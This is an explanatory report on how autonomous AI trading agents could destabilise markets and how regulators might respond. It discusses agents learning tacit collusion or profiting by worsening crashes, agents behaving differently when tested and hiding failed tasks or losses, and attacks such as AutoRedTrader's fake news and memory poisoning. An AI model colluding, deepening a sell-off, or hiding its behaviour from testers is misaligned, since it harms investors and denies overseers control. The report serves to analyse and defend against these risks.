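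Agents can also cause harm together. Suppose two dealers use agents to quote prices for the supermarket's shares, and each tells its agent to earn as much as possible. Over time, both agents learn that they earn more when neither undercuts the other. Customers then pay more to trade, even though neither dealer planned it and the agents never exchanged a message. A dealer might miss the problem when checking its own agent, because the agent would be following a sensible instruction.

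### Hall's thought experiment

Hall made most of this argument in his May 2024 speech, two years before Breeden's. He separated model failure, in which a model does not do what people asked, from misspecification, in which the request turns out to be a mistake. He said he was not seeing these risks in the market at the time.

Hall took his example of model failure from image recognition. In 2014 researchers altered a picture of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, and a neural network then classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. Hall asked whether a tiny change in prices could flip a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell" in the same way. The model's manager would struggle to tell whether it had made an error or found a real pattern that people could not see.

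He illustrated misspecification with the story of a machine that maximises paperclip production until it has consumed the world's resources. In a more modest example, an AI trained to maximise its score in a computer game circles endlessly, collecting bonus points. For a trader, the score is profit, while the public needs stable markets and accurate prices. Pursuing profit often serves that need, because a trader who buys underpriced shares also corrects their price.

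Hall then imagined two trading algorithms, "Val" and "Flo". Val estimates what an asset is worth, buying when it is cheap and selling when it is expensive. Flo predicts what other traders will do next. If a share is already cheap but Flo predicts more selling, it sells too, pushing the price further below what the share is worth. Some high-frequency algorithms already do something similar, placing small orders to test how other traders respond.

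A sudden wave of selling hurts Val but can be profitable for Flo. Hall worried that this would give Flo a reason to make such waves larger or more frequent.

### How an agent could learn that crashes pay

The FPC adopted this idea in the Bank of England's April 2025 report on AI, suggesting that trading models might learn that periods of stress offer more chances to profit, and then act to make stress more likely. Nobody would have to give them that aim, because in reinforcement learning a program tries different actions and repeats the ones that earn the most reward, which could be profit.

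Causing a price fall is normally a poor way to make money. Suppose an agent borrows shares and sells them, planning to buy them back at a lower price. Its sales push the price down by 1%, so it receives 0.5% less than the starting price on average. If nobody else sells, its purchases push the price back up to where it started, so it pays the same average price it received and makes no profit.

The result changes if other investors have borrowed heavily. In the earlier model of forced selling, each 1% fall triggers sales that take a further k% off the price, so the agent's 1% becomes a total fall of 1 / (1 − k)%. If the agent buys back after the forced sales have finished, and its purchases raise the price by only 1%, its profit as a percentage of the amount it sold is roughly:

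**profit = 1 / (1 − k) − 1 = k / (1 − k)**

| k | Total fall | Profit on £50 million of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | nothing |
| 0.5 | 2% | £0.5 million |
| 0.8 | 5% | £2 million |
| 0.9 | 10% | £4.5 million |

An agent that tries this in a calm market loses a little on trading costs and mostly stops. If it happens to try again when borrowing is high and buyers are scarce, it makes a large profit, and its training strengthens the link between those conditions and selling. After enough repetitions, it sells whenever it detects those conditions, even if it has no concept of a crash.

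The example also shows why Hall thought the tendency might stay hidden on a normal day and appear suddenly when a shock hits. A firm that tested the agent with k near zero would see it make few such sales and might reasonably conclude it was safe.

To worsen a crash, the agent would need to place orders large enough to move the price, which rules out most small investors. It would also need to practise in a market that reacts to its orders, either through live trading or in a simulation with other agents. Historical prices do not change in response to pretend orders, so an agent trained only on them could learn to profit from a crash but not to worsen one. An LLM agent might need less practice, since books and articles describe how traders have bet against investors who were forced to sell. Those accounts would make the strategy easier to find, but they are not evidence that an LLM agent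 would use it.

The Bank of England report also suggested that models might exploit weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies and so trigger or amplify price moves. LLM agents have such weaknesses. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a system called AutoRedTrader, which wrote fake financial news and refined it according to how a trading agent reacted. The survey reports that 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. In another experiment it covers, a rival changed only how market data was presented, leaving every number correct, and pricing still shifted. Researchers designed these attacks, so the results do not show that a profit-seeking agent would discover them unprompted.

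### How trading programs learned not to compete

Hall had experimental evidence for collusion. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024) in which a few "informed AI speculators" know something about an asset's value and other traders buy and sell at random. The speculators are reinforcement-learning programs, similar to the Q-learners that redeemed too often from a fund in the European Central Bank experiment. Each one learns to maximise its own profit, without being told to cooperate.

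A simpler market with two informed traders shows why they might. A share costs £2.00, and both traders know it is worth £2.30. Every 10,000 shares they buy raises the price by 1p, and both pay the final price. Each trader's profit is the number of shares it buys times the gap between £2.30 and that price.

| What the traders do | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 100,000 each | £2.20 | £10,000 each |
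| Both hold back | 75,000 each | £2.15 | £11,250 each |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 75,000 and 112,500 | about £2.19 | £8,438 and £12,656 |

If they trade only once, each does better by buying more while the other holds back. But if they trade every day, the other trader can respond. Suppose each buys 75,000 shares as long as the price ends at £2.15, and switches to 100,000 for a while if it ends higher. A trader who buys 112,500 gains £1,406 that day but then loses £1,250 on each day that both buy 100,000, and is worse off overall if this lasts two days or more.

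This is a price-trigger strategy. The traders do not need to communicate, because each can tell from the price whether the other has held back. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's programs learned such strategies when there was little random trading.

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could no longer tell from the price what a rival had done, so price triggers stopped working. The programs still earned more than they would have by competing, because they learned to trade too cautiously. The hot stove effect can explain how. Suppose random purchases push the price up by another 15p. A trader who bought 112,500 shares while the other held back now loses about £4,200, whereas one who bought 75,000 breaks even. After a few such losses, a program gives large orders a low score and rarely tries them again, so it doesn't discover that they earn more on average. After a lucky gain, by contrast,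 the program repeats the order and corrects its score. If all the programs become too cautious, they all profit, although none is punishing the others.

In some settings, the speculators' profits were almost as high as if they had traded as a cartel. Their behaviour also made prices less informative and the market less liquid. In the two-trader example, the price stops at £2.15 instead of £2.20 when both traders hold back. It therefore reflects less of the good news, and anyone selling that day receives 5p less per share.

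This is strong evidence that competition can weaken without any agreement, at least in a simulation. It is less clear how often this would happen in a large market. A newcomer that knew the share was worth £2.30 could buy as much as it liked and take some of the profit. The more traders there are, the harder it is for all of them to limit their trading. Collusion is more plausible where a few dealers meet repeatedly, as in some corporate bond markets.

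### Whether LLM agents would do the same

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied reinforcement-learning programs, so their result does not establish that LLM agents collude when they trade. The two kinds of trader may differ most when random trading is heavy. In the fund experiment, copies of the R1 model avoided the Q-learners' trap by working out average payoffs from a description of the fund. LLM agents might avoid learning excessive caution for the same reason.

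LLM agents could adopt price triggers more easily. Textbooks explain how rivals who meet repeatedly can sustain high profits, and an LLM agent could apply that reasoning without thousands of rounds of practice. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, developers also now use reinforcement learning to tune LLMs directly on trading rewards. This would give an LLM agent the same incentive as the simulated speculators.

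The selling rule that spread among Opus agents in the October 2026 trading experiment is at most a hint of collusion, because the agents communicated openly and the rule did not limit competition.

Hall also cited research suggesting that agents trained together may develop ways of communicating that people cannot interpret, and may influence what each other learns. If so, a firm could test its agent thoroughly, put it into a market with other firms' agents, and find months later that it was trading differently.

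Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in "Principals and Agents", which the Bank of England's *Speeches* lists as a talk to a workshop on quantitative finance. In economics, a principal is someone who relies on another person, the agent, whose interests are different. Hall warned that autonomous AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. In October 2025, he had told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

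Collusion between dealers can reduce a market's liquidity, because dealers provide much of it by offering to buy and sell at any time. If two dealers buy the supermarket's shares at £1.99 and sell them at £2.01, a fund that buys 100,000 shares and later sells them at the same quotes loses £2,000. If the dealers' agents learn to quote £1.97 and £2.03, the fund loses £6,000. Higher costs discourage trading on ordinary days. In a crisis, agents that had learned to hold back might also buy less from forced sellers, which would raise k.

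### What recent incidents show about trading

In November 2026 the FPC judged that recent incidents had "further illustrated" how hard it is to control increasingly autonomous agents, which could act against the objectives their developers and users intended. According to the Bank of England's Record, the difficulty applied both to individual agents and to how several agents behave together.

This was firmer than the FPC's language in April 2025, when it wrote about what models might do. But the judgement appears under operational risks, alongside cyber attacks and outages at technology suppliers. The committee did not link the incidents to the year's market falls.

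The incidents are most relevant to trading agents that depart from their instructions. A fund's agent may run on the same LLM as a coding agent, and an LLM that tends to hide failed tasks could also hide trading losses.

Trading agents can also start to behave wrongly while their stated goal stays the same. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* explains that LLM agents keep memories and beliefs from one session to the next, and that someone can corrupt these without triggering the firm's risk controls. In the survey's hypothetical example, an agent reads a false headline about an upgrade for Nvidia on day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It then buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. A supplier might also update the underlying model, so the version placing orders is no longer the one the firm tested.

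The incidents are weaker evidence that agents will learn to cause crashes or to collude. Those outcomes depend on how firms reward their agents, how often the same agents interact, and whether their orders can move prices. An agent that disobeys an instruction in an office task reveals little about any of these. In April 2026 Breeden told the Treasury Committee that firms had not yet adopted agentic AI in a way that posed a systemic risk. For now, learned collusion between LLM trading agents is a reason to test them before giving them more freedom.

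### Would existing limits restrain them?

One reply to these worries is that firms already limit their traders' losses, and the law already forbids market abuse. Hall accepted much of this. Human traders can also profit by making a fall worse, and the FCA deals with that through its market-abuse rules. Managers must ensure that their algorithms comply, whatever technology they use.

Hall was cautiously optimistic that agents could also learn the rules. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic described training a model to follow a written "constitution", and regulators or exchanges could require a trading agent's constitution to include their rule books. He thought firms would have to keep reinforcing the rules, because models can forget what they have learned. Firms would also need to test whether an agent gave weight to compliance itself, "rather than just not getting caught".

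Loss limits work best against an agent that is broken. If a small change in prices flips it to "strong sell" by mistake, it will probably lose money, reach its limit and stop. Loss limits do little about an agent whose bad behaviour is profitable. The agent that sells into a fragile market makes £2 million when k is 0.8, and the two traders who hold back make £11,250 a day each instead of £10,000. None of them comes near a loss limit. A firm could investigate unusually high profits, which might expose the £2 million, but an extra £1,250 a day would look like good trading.

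Limits on the size of orders would do more to prevent deliberate crashes. Suppose a firm allows its agent to sell only £5 million of shares, enough to move the price by 0.1% instead of 1%. With k at 0.8, the total fall shrinks from 5% to 0.5%, and the agent's profit drops from £2 million to about £20,000. Trading costs could use up much of that profit. But if ten firms' agents learned the same strategy and sold at the same time, together they would cause the original 5% fall while each stayed within its limit.

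Market-abuse law is well suited to recognisable tricks, such as spreading false news or placing orders only to cancel them. It is harder to apply to an agent that sells in a weak market. Selling shares because their price is likely to fall is normally legal, but the same orders may be manipulation if their purpose is to set off other people's forced sales.

### Why intent is hard to prove

In the UK, the FCA can penalise trades that give a false or misleading signal without proving that anyone meant to mislead, but criminal prosecutors generally have to prove a person's state of mind. Collusion under competition law requires an agreement or some other coordination between firms, so rivals who watch the same prices and independently adapt to one another do not normally break the law.

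In an ordinary cartel case, investigators look for meetings, phone calls and messages. Two agents using price triggers would leave none of these. Their developers might truthfully say that they asked the agents only for profit and never discussed rivals. Whether the agents' managers should still be held responsible for the result does not depend on finding a hidden agreement.

Records of the agents' orders would help investigators less than they do with older algorithms, whose rules investigators can read. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that such records show what an LLM agent ordered but not why. The agent can supply a written explanation, but it may misstate the cause, and the same agent may decide differently when rerun with the same information. When several agents are involved, it is also hard to tell which one caused a failure. On a test of failed multi-agent tasks,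 the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%.

An agent in the two-trader market could therefore place the same 75,000-share order for at least three reasons. It may be holding back because it expects a rival to retaliate, it may have learned to be too cautious from a few unlucky losses, or its owner may have told it to limit risk.

Investigators could learn more by testing a copy of the agent in a simulated market. They could make the price end higher than the agent expects and see whether it buys more aggressively for a few rounds before holding back again. That pattern would suggest a price trigger, because a merely cautious agent would have no reason to retaliate. Hall recommended this general kind of testing, in simulated markets with several agents, and wanted firms to repeat it because an agent's behaviour can change as it learns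 from others.

Even a clear result would show only how the agent behaves, not that anyone at the firm intended that behavior. The result would also be reliable only if the tested copy behaved as the agent does in the market, and Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently when tested.

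## Whether trading halts and kill switches would contain a crash

In June, Breeden raised the question of a market-wide kill switch. Its appeal is that a regulator could stop an agent from selling without knowing why it was selling. Exchanges and trading firms already use narrower versions, and past crashes provide some evidence of when these help.

### The controls that exist

| Control | Who operates it | When it acts | What it stops |
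|---|---|---|---|
| Order limit | A trading firm or its broker | An order is too large, or exceeds the firm's credit | That order |
| Kill switch | A trading firm | Staff or an automatic rule activate it | The firm's unexecuted orders |
| Single-share pause (US) | Exchanges | A large company's share price stays 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes for 15 seconds | Trading in that share for five minutes |
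| Market-wide halt (US) | Exchanges | The S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close | All share trading, for 15 minutes or, after a 20% fall, the rest of the day |

The law already requires controls inside firms. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that US Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The EU regulation RTS 6 requires algorithmic trading firms to check orders before sending them and to be able to cancel any or all orders that have not yet traded. The UK kept the RTS 6 requirements when it left the EU.

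The London Stock Exchange pauses trading in a single share when its price moves too far, then restarts it with an auction that matches the waiting orders at one price. The FCA can also order trading venues to suspend a share or bond to protect investors or keep markets orderly. But the UK has no automatic halt for the whole share market. No other European country has one either, according to *5 things you should know about*, a guide to market-wide circuit breakers by the trading firm Optiver.

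The larger gap in the coverage of trading halts is in bonds and currencies. Dealers and their clients trade most gilts, corporate bonds and currencies directly with one another or over several competing electronic platforms. If one platform pauses, its users can trade elsewhere, so no single operator can stop the market. In October 2016 the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes during early Asian trading, and no exchange could have halted all dealing in it.

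A trading halt might not have been the right remedy for the September 2022 crisis in UK government bonds (gilts). Pension-related funds that had borrowed against gilts had to sell them as prices fell, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England ended the spiral by buying about £19 billion of gilts. A halt would have stopped the sales, but the funds would still have owed their lenders cash and might have sold shares or corporate bonds to raise it.

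### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share prices were already falling because of worries about European government debt. Shortly after 2.30 pm they fell more than 5% further within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff at two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

An investment fund had begun selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500, at about 2.32 pm to protect a $75 billion portfolio against a fall. Its program was set to target 9% of all trading in the contract, so it could sell faster as panic drove up the volume.

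At 2.45 pm and 28 seconds, the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. They were designed to do this when the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. In the half-second before the pause, sales of 1,100 contracts had pushed the price down by more than 1%. After the pause, it rose by nearly 4% in three minutes, according to Senate testimony by the exchange's chairman, Duffy (2010).

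The fund's program did not change its behaviour during those five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, citing the regulators' final findings, reported that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and kept selling until 2.51 pm as the market rose. Prices recovered because buyers came back. This is good evidence that a pause can help even when a large seller resumes with the same instructions, but it is only one episode, and other sellers may have used the pause to cancel orders.

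The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), argued that the fund had not caused the crash. It said the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the crash. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but if it was right, most of the selling that the pause interrupted came from other traders.

The pause also covered only futures. About 14% of US-listed securities fell further than the wider market, and some traded for a penny. Between 2.45 and 2.55 pm, when futures had already begun to recover, investors were still selling to placeholder bids, which dealers post far below the market and never expect to honour.

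Benzinga's *SEC Report* noted that no market-wide halt began that day. The first halt then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the market fell about 9% at its worst. The article also quotes the regulators' finding that many firms had their own trading pauses. A firm that pauses protects itself but also withdraws its offers to buy. If forty firms' kill switches have similar thresholds, all of those firms can stop buying at once.

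US exchanges introduced single-share pauses after the crash. In April 2013 they adopted today's lower market-wide thresholds, which are measured on the S&P 500. According to the SEC, the old thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow.

### Four days in January 2016

China introduced market-wide halts at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day.

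The index fell 5% on 4 January, the first trading day, which triggered a halt. The fall reached 7% seven minutes after trading resumed, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). Investors had hurried to sell before the second halt locked them in. On 7 January the market was open for only 14 minutes before closing for the day, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016).

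China's securities regulator suspended the system that evening and said it had amplified volatility. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reported criticism that the thresholds were too low. They would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer. Investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including the expiry of a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders, so the halts cannot explain the whole fall.

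The thresholds for the two halts were also only two percentage points apart, so after a 5% fall, an investor could reasonably expect that within minutes they would be unable to sell. In the US, the index has to fall another six percentage points after the first halt to trigger the second, which stops trading for only 15 minutes.

### The rush before a halt

Economists call this rush the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to attract the price. Suppose a fund must raise cash by the end of the day, and the market is one point away from a halt. Selling gradually would cost the fund 0.4% in worse prices, and selling everything now would cost 1%. If a halt traps the fund before it has sold, it will have to borrow in a hurry, at a cost of 3%. When the probability of a halt is p:

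**expected cost of waiting = 0.4 × (1 − p) + 3 × p %**

Once p is above about 23%, waiting costs more than 1%, so the fund sells immediately. Its sale brings the halt closer, which raises p for everyone else.

AI agents could make this worse. Many people don't know where the thresholds are, but an agent can look them up and do this calculation for every holding in seconds. But an agent could also learn to wait if halts had usually brought prices back up. No experiment has tested how LLM agents behave as a halt approaches.

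The evidence from human markets is mixed. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which volatility rises sharply near the threshold for a halt, making a halt more likely, and found support for the model in market data. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the 2016 halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to adjust to news.

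The US experience in March 2020 was better. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, and each fall triggered a 15-minute trading halt. The World Federation of Exchanges found that selling pressure eased afterwards and that traders had held back just before the halts. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) judged that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Both bodies represent exchanges, which run the halts.

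March 2020 was also a weak test of the magnet effect. On three of the four days, the index reached the threshold within six minutes of the market opening, once after a single second, so investors had little time to see the halt coming and trade before it. On the other day, 18 March, the fall built up over a couple of hours. The halts did not reverse the falls, either. The index closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, including a 12% fall on 16 March.

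Triggering halts by volatility, rather than at a fixed price, might reduce the rush to trade before a halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* found in a theoretical model that this change weakened the rush, known as the magnet effect. Traders would have no single price at which to expect a halt, although agents could still learn to predict one from volatility.

### Selling elsewhere, and broken hedges

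If only one venue pauses, sellers can go to another. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in some shares to let buyers gather. Some market participants told CFTC and SEC staff that this had sent orders to exchanges with fewer buyers, while others said it had drawn in buyers and softened the fall. The staff's preliminary report did not resolve the disagreement. If the UK halted trading in a British company whose shares also trade abroad, sellers could likewise go to a foreign exchange.

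Halts can also stop traders from hedging, which means taking a second position to offset losses on the first. Suppose a dealer buys £10 million of shares from panicking investors and sells £10 million of index futures, so that it loses little if the whole market falls. If futures trading stops, the dealer can't hedge further purchases this way and may refuse to buy more shares, even though the halt was meant to bring buyers back.

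US exchanges have reduced this problem by coordinating. After a 7% or 13% fall stops share trading, index futures now reopen five minutes before shares do. Dealers can then see a price for the whole market, and hedge, before quoting prices for individual shares. A similar sequence would be hard to arrange for corporate bonds, which trade in many places and sometimes go days without trading.

### How many agents make a crash

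Two researchers at Texas A&M University tested some of these controls on AI agents in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, published in September 2026. They first asked three LLMs, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, what they would do with 300 shares in various market conditions. When an unconfirmed headline reported that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they almost always sold all their shares.

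The models differed more when the only signal was a falling price. Luna did nothing. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its holding had already lost money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it had lost money on them.

The researchers then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents followed these measured decisions. Each agent held 300 shares worth $100 each and made one decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Other programs, called value traders, bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

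Those settings give a rough idea of how many agents the market could withstand. If all the agents sell within four minutes, the price falls until the value traders are buying as fast as the agents sell:

**fall in dollars = (number of agents × 300 shares / 240 seconds) / 80**

The fall is about $3 with 200 agents and about $6 with 400. The simulated falls were larger, because each agent sold its shares in one block and prices became more sensitive to sales as volatility rose. The researchers counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. After a false headline, DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, there was a flash crash in every run, whichever model the agents used.

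The speed of selling mattered more than the number of shares. Two hundred agents held only 60,000 shares between them. A separate program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, with no agents in the market, lowered the price by 2.6%.

Agents could also turn that ordinary selling into a crash without any false news. With 300 DeepSeek agents in the market, the same program led to a crash in 94% of runs because the agents sold as the price fell. Luna agents made no difference. Gemini agents also caused crashes, but it took far more of them.

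These numbers are for a thinly traded share, in which about $12 million of sales over ten minutes moves the price by 2.6%. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. The US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026, so 1,500 is about 1% of them. But those 1,500 agents would all have to own the same share and respond to the same headline the way a single model does, which is much less likely than the percentage suggests.

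### Which controls worked

The researchers tested several controls on 400 agents. A price freeze blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, without waiting for the LLM to decide. A loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full holding. A news check kept agents from acting on a headline until a second source confirmed it. The table shows the average largest fall with DeepSeek agents, including in a market where a bigger seller had already caused a crash.

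| Control | False headline | Ordinary large sale | Crash already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| US-style single-share pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| News check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Price freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause had the least effect, even though regulators designed it for sudden falls in a single share. After the false headline, it did not start in any of 300 runs, because the price fell too gradually. Suppose a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. Its average price over the last five minutes is then $96.80, and the pause starts only if the price falls 5% below that average, to $91.96, so the share has lost 8% without triggering it. If the share had dropped within a few seconds, it would have triggered the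 pause at about $95.

When a pause did start, the agents' orders waited in a queue and went through afterwards. In the scenario where a crash was already under way, trading paused about twice per run, but the agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

The loss limit worked because it stopped agents without selling their shares. When the researchers replaced it with a stop-loss order that sold everything after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 runs ended with the price down by more than half, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own limits. The stop-loss was the most dangerous control in the experiment when used in a crowd of similar funds, although a fund might think of it as its safest.

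This supports firm-level controls that act before the exchange does, but existing law does not require the specific versions that worked. RTS 6 requires a kill switch but does not specify what price fall should trigger it. Rule 15c3-5 limits credit and capital but not trading losses. Many of the systems people build on may have neither control. None of the 15 academic designs the researchers reviewed described a way to stop trading without first consulting the LLM. However, those are research prototypes, and banks' systems may be better protected.

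The freeze also stopped agents when the market was calm, an average of 0.6 times an hour for 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for Gemini agents, though a looser threshold reduced these false alarms. A more serious weakness of the simulation is that its value traders never ran out of money or willingness to buy, and the freeze did not apply to them. If AI agents were also the main buyers, a freeze would remove the orders that ended the crash.

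### Restarting the same agents

An agent that sold because of a headline will probably sell again after a pause if its model, instructions and information have not changed. The pause helps only if something changes in the meantime. Buyers may arrive, as in 2010, the company may deny the report, or a fund manager may notice that the agent has misread it. In the earlier model of forced selling, a pause after three rounds would cut a 10% fall to about 6% if it brought back enough buyers to lower k from 0.8 to 0.5. If k stayed at 0.8, the fall would still reach 10%.

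The right length for a trading halt depends on what needs to happen during it. In 2010, five seconds was enough for trading firms to enter and cancel orders. Fifteen minutes may be enough for a person to check a headline and switch off one agent. It is unlikely to be enough for an LLM supplier to find a fault in a new release, replace it and persuade hundreds of funds that the replacement is safe. If a faulty model caused a meltdown like the one Breeden described, authorities might need to keep the agents using it out of the market after everyone else resumed trading.

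A control that stopped only AI agents would let other investors keep trading, but regulators cannot yet identify agents' orders. It could also make a sell-off worse. Suppose investors want to sell 1 million shares and buy 800,000, and agents account for 300,000 of the sales and 400,000 of the purchases. Switching off the agents would leave 700,000 shares for sale and buyers for only 400,000, so the surplus would grow from 200,000 to 300,000. A halt for everyone avoids this risk and does not require identifying AI orders, but it also prevents people who need cash from selling.

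### Stronger markets and more varied agents

The other safeguards Breeden listed would act before a crash. She asked whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, which depends largely on how many buyers remain when prices fall. In the Texas A&M simulation, doubling the number of value traders cut the worst fall in a crash already under way from 17.3% to 8.6%, even with 400 DeepSeek agents selling. It also prevented 200 agents from causing any crashes after a false headline.

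Using a mixture of the three LLMs helped less. It reduced the fall in the same crash to 12.8%, mainly because Luna agents did not sell when prices fell. But variety among suppliers protects a market only if their models make different mistakes. All three models reacted badly to the headline, and 200 agents still crashed the market in 92% of runs after it.

Giving agents different instructions had mixed effects. When the researchers told some agents to act as long-term savers and others as day traders, retirees or other types of investor, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in only 4% of headline runs, but 400 still crashed it in every run. The varied instructions also made Luna agents more dangerous in a falling market, because some of them now followed trends.

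Varying the timing worked better. When agents made decisions at intervals of one to ten minutes, instead of all at four-minute intervals, 400 of them crashed the market in 13% of runs. With 600 agents, the market crashed in 97% of runs, so varying the timing raised the number needed for a crash but did not remove the danger. Real agents already run on different schedules, so the standard version of the experiment probably underestimates how many it would take to cause a crash.

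### Public aims in an agent's objective

Breeden also asked whether an agent's objective could include public policy aims. One way would be to make the agent count some of the harm its trades do to others:

**score = client's gain − w × other investors' losses**

Suppose an agent can save its client £30,000 by selling £1 million of shares in a company worth £5 billion. The sale lowers the price by 0.02%, which takes £1 million off the value of everyone's holdings. The agent keeps the shares if w, the weight it gives to that loss relative to its client's saving, is above 0.03.

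In practice, nobody can measure those losses so precisely. If the company is in trouble, its share price ought to fall, and an agent that refuses to sell only delays the fall. The fund's client bears the cost of that delay, even though the fund has a duty to act in the client's interests. A rival fund that sets w at zero can sell first. Firms would therefore have little reason to adopt such an objective unless regulators required it of everyone, and the regulators would then have to choose w.

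A simple limit on selling in a crisis would be easier to check, but it needs careful design. The fund that sold futures in 2010 kept to its 9% share of trading and still sold 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. A limit on contracts per minute would have slowed its selling but might have left its portfolio unprotected for longer.

### Rehearsing a crash

Simulations could help authorities choose better thresholds for trading halts and kill switches before a crash happens. In the Bank's existing exercises, staff at banks and funds decide each response, which takes time, so the Bank can explore only a few scenarios. If firms supplied copies of their agents, the Bank could run the same shock thousands of times, varying the length of pauses or the level of loss limits. Project Logos could provide some of the methods.

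The "digital twin" that Breeden suggested would be useful for this purpose only if it included firms' holdings and debts as well as their agents, because lenders can force a fund to sell. The Bank would struggle to get that information from overseas hedge funds, and a supplier's next update could make the copies of the agents out of date.

Even a less complete simulation could expose a badly designed control. The Texas A&M researchers used only one artificial share and three LLMs, and found that a trading pause based on a five-minute average can miss a four-minute crash. The Bank could run the same check on the London Stock Exchange's thresholds before it has a model of the whole system.

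## Whether financial rules need to change

If tests showed that a loss limit or a trading pause worked badly with AI agents, regulators would have to decide whether to change the rules and whether the new rules should mention AI. Current UK trading rules mostly don't mention it. For example, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel its outstanding orders, whether they came from a simple price rule or an LLM.

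Many firms think this technology-neutral approach is enough, and for years the regulators agreed. The FCA has argued that its rulebook is flexible enough to apply to AI, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. Matthew Connell, policy director of a professional body for financial advisers, said that good governance could handle the risks "without the need for AI-specific regulation", in CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee’s report on AI in financial services*. In June 2026, Breeden said that autonomous agents might require something more. Parliament's Treasury Committee had complained in January that the authorities were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by waiting.

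The Committee and the regulators disagreed mostly about how quickly to act. The Committee's main demands relied on existing rules and powers, and Connell welcomed its report. In June, Breeden raised the different question of whether rules written for older trading programs still work when a program chooses its own strategy.

There is a good case for writing rules that don't single out AI. Leveraged ETFs and indebted funds amplified the market falls of 2026 by following simple formulas, and a rule written only for LLM agents would not have covered them. A firm could also avoid such a rule by redesigning its system to fall outside the definition. The technology also changes quickly. The Bank and the FCA published a discussion paper on AI in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and a rule based on the AI of that time would soon have been outdated.

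But neutrally worded rules can still be based on older technology. Firms must test a trading algorithm before they use it and review any material change, which works well for a program that changes only when a developer edits it. An agent that stores past news may trade differently on Friday than on Monday, even though nobody has made a change that a compliance officer would record.

### The Committee's demands and the Bank's reply

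The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, found that three quarters of UK financial firms were using AI and criticised the speed of the regulators' response (Mitton and Smith, 2026, *AI in financial services*). The Committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It also wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection and individual accountability rules apply to AI, and the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud providers under direct oversight by the same deadline.

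The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA rejected the "wait and see" criticism in replies the Committee published on 16 April. They said existing frameworks applied to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk, according to FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026).

In the Bank's reply, dated 1 April, Breeden wrote that the Bank had "invested heavily in analysing" the risks. She listed the 2022 discussion paper, new principles in 2023 for managing banks' models, regular surveys, and meetings with firms, including some that the Bank does not regulate. In May 2025 the Bank and the FCA had also set up an AI Consortium of outside experts. One of its projects was on how AI might speed up contagion in financial markets.

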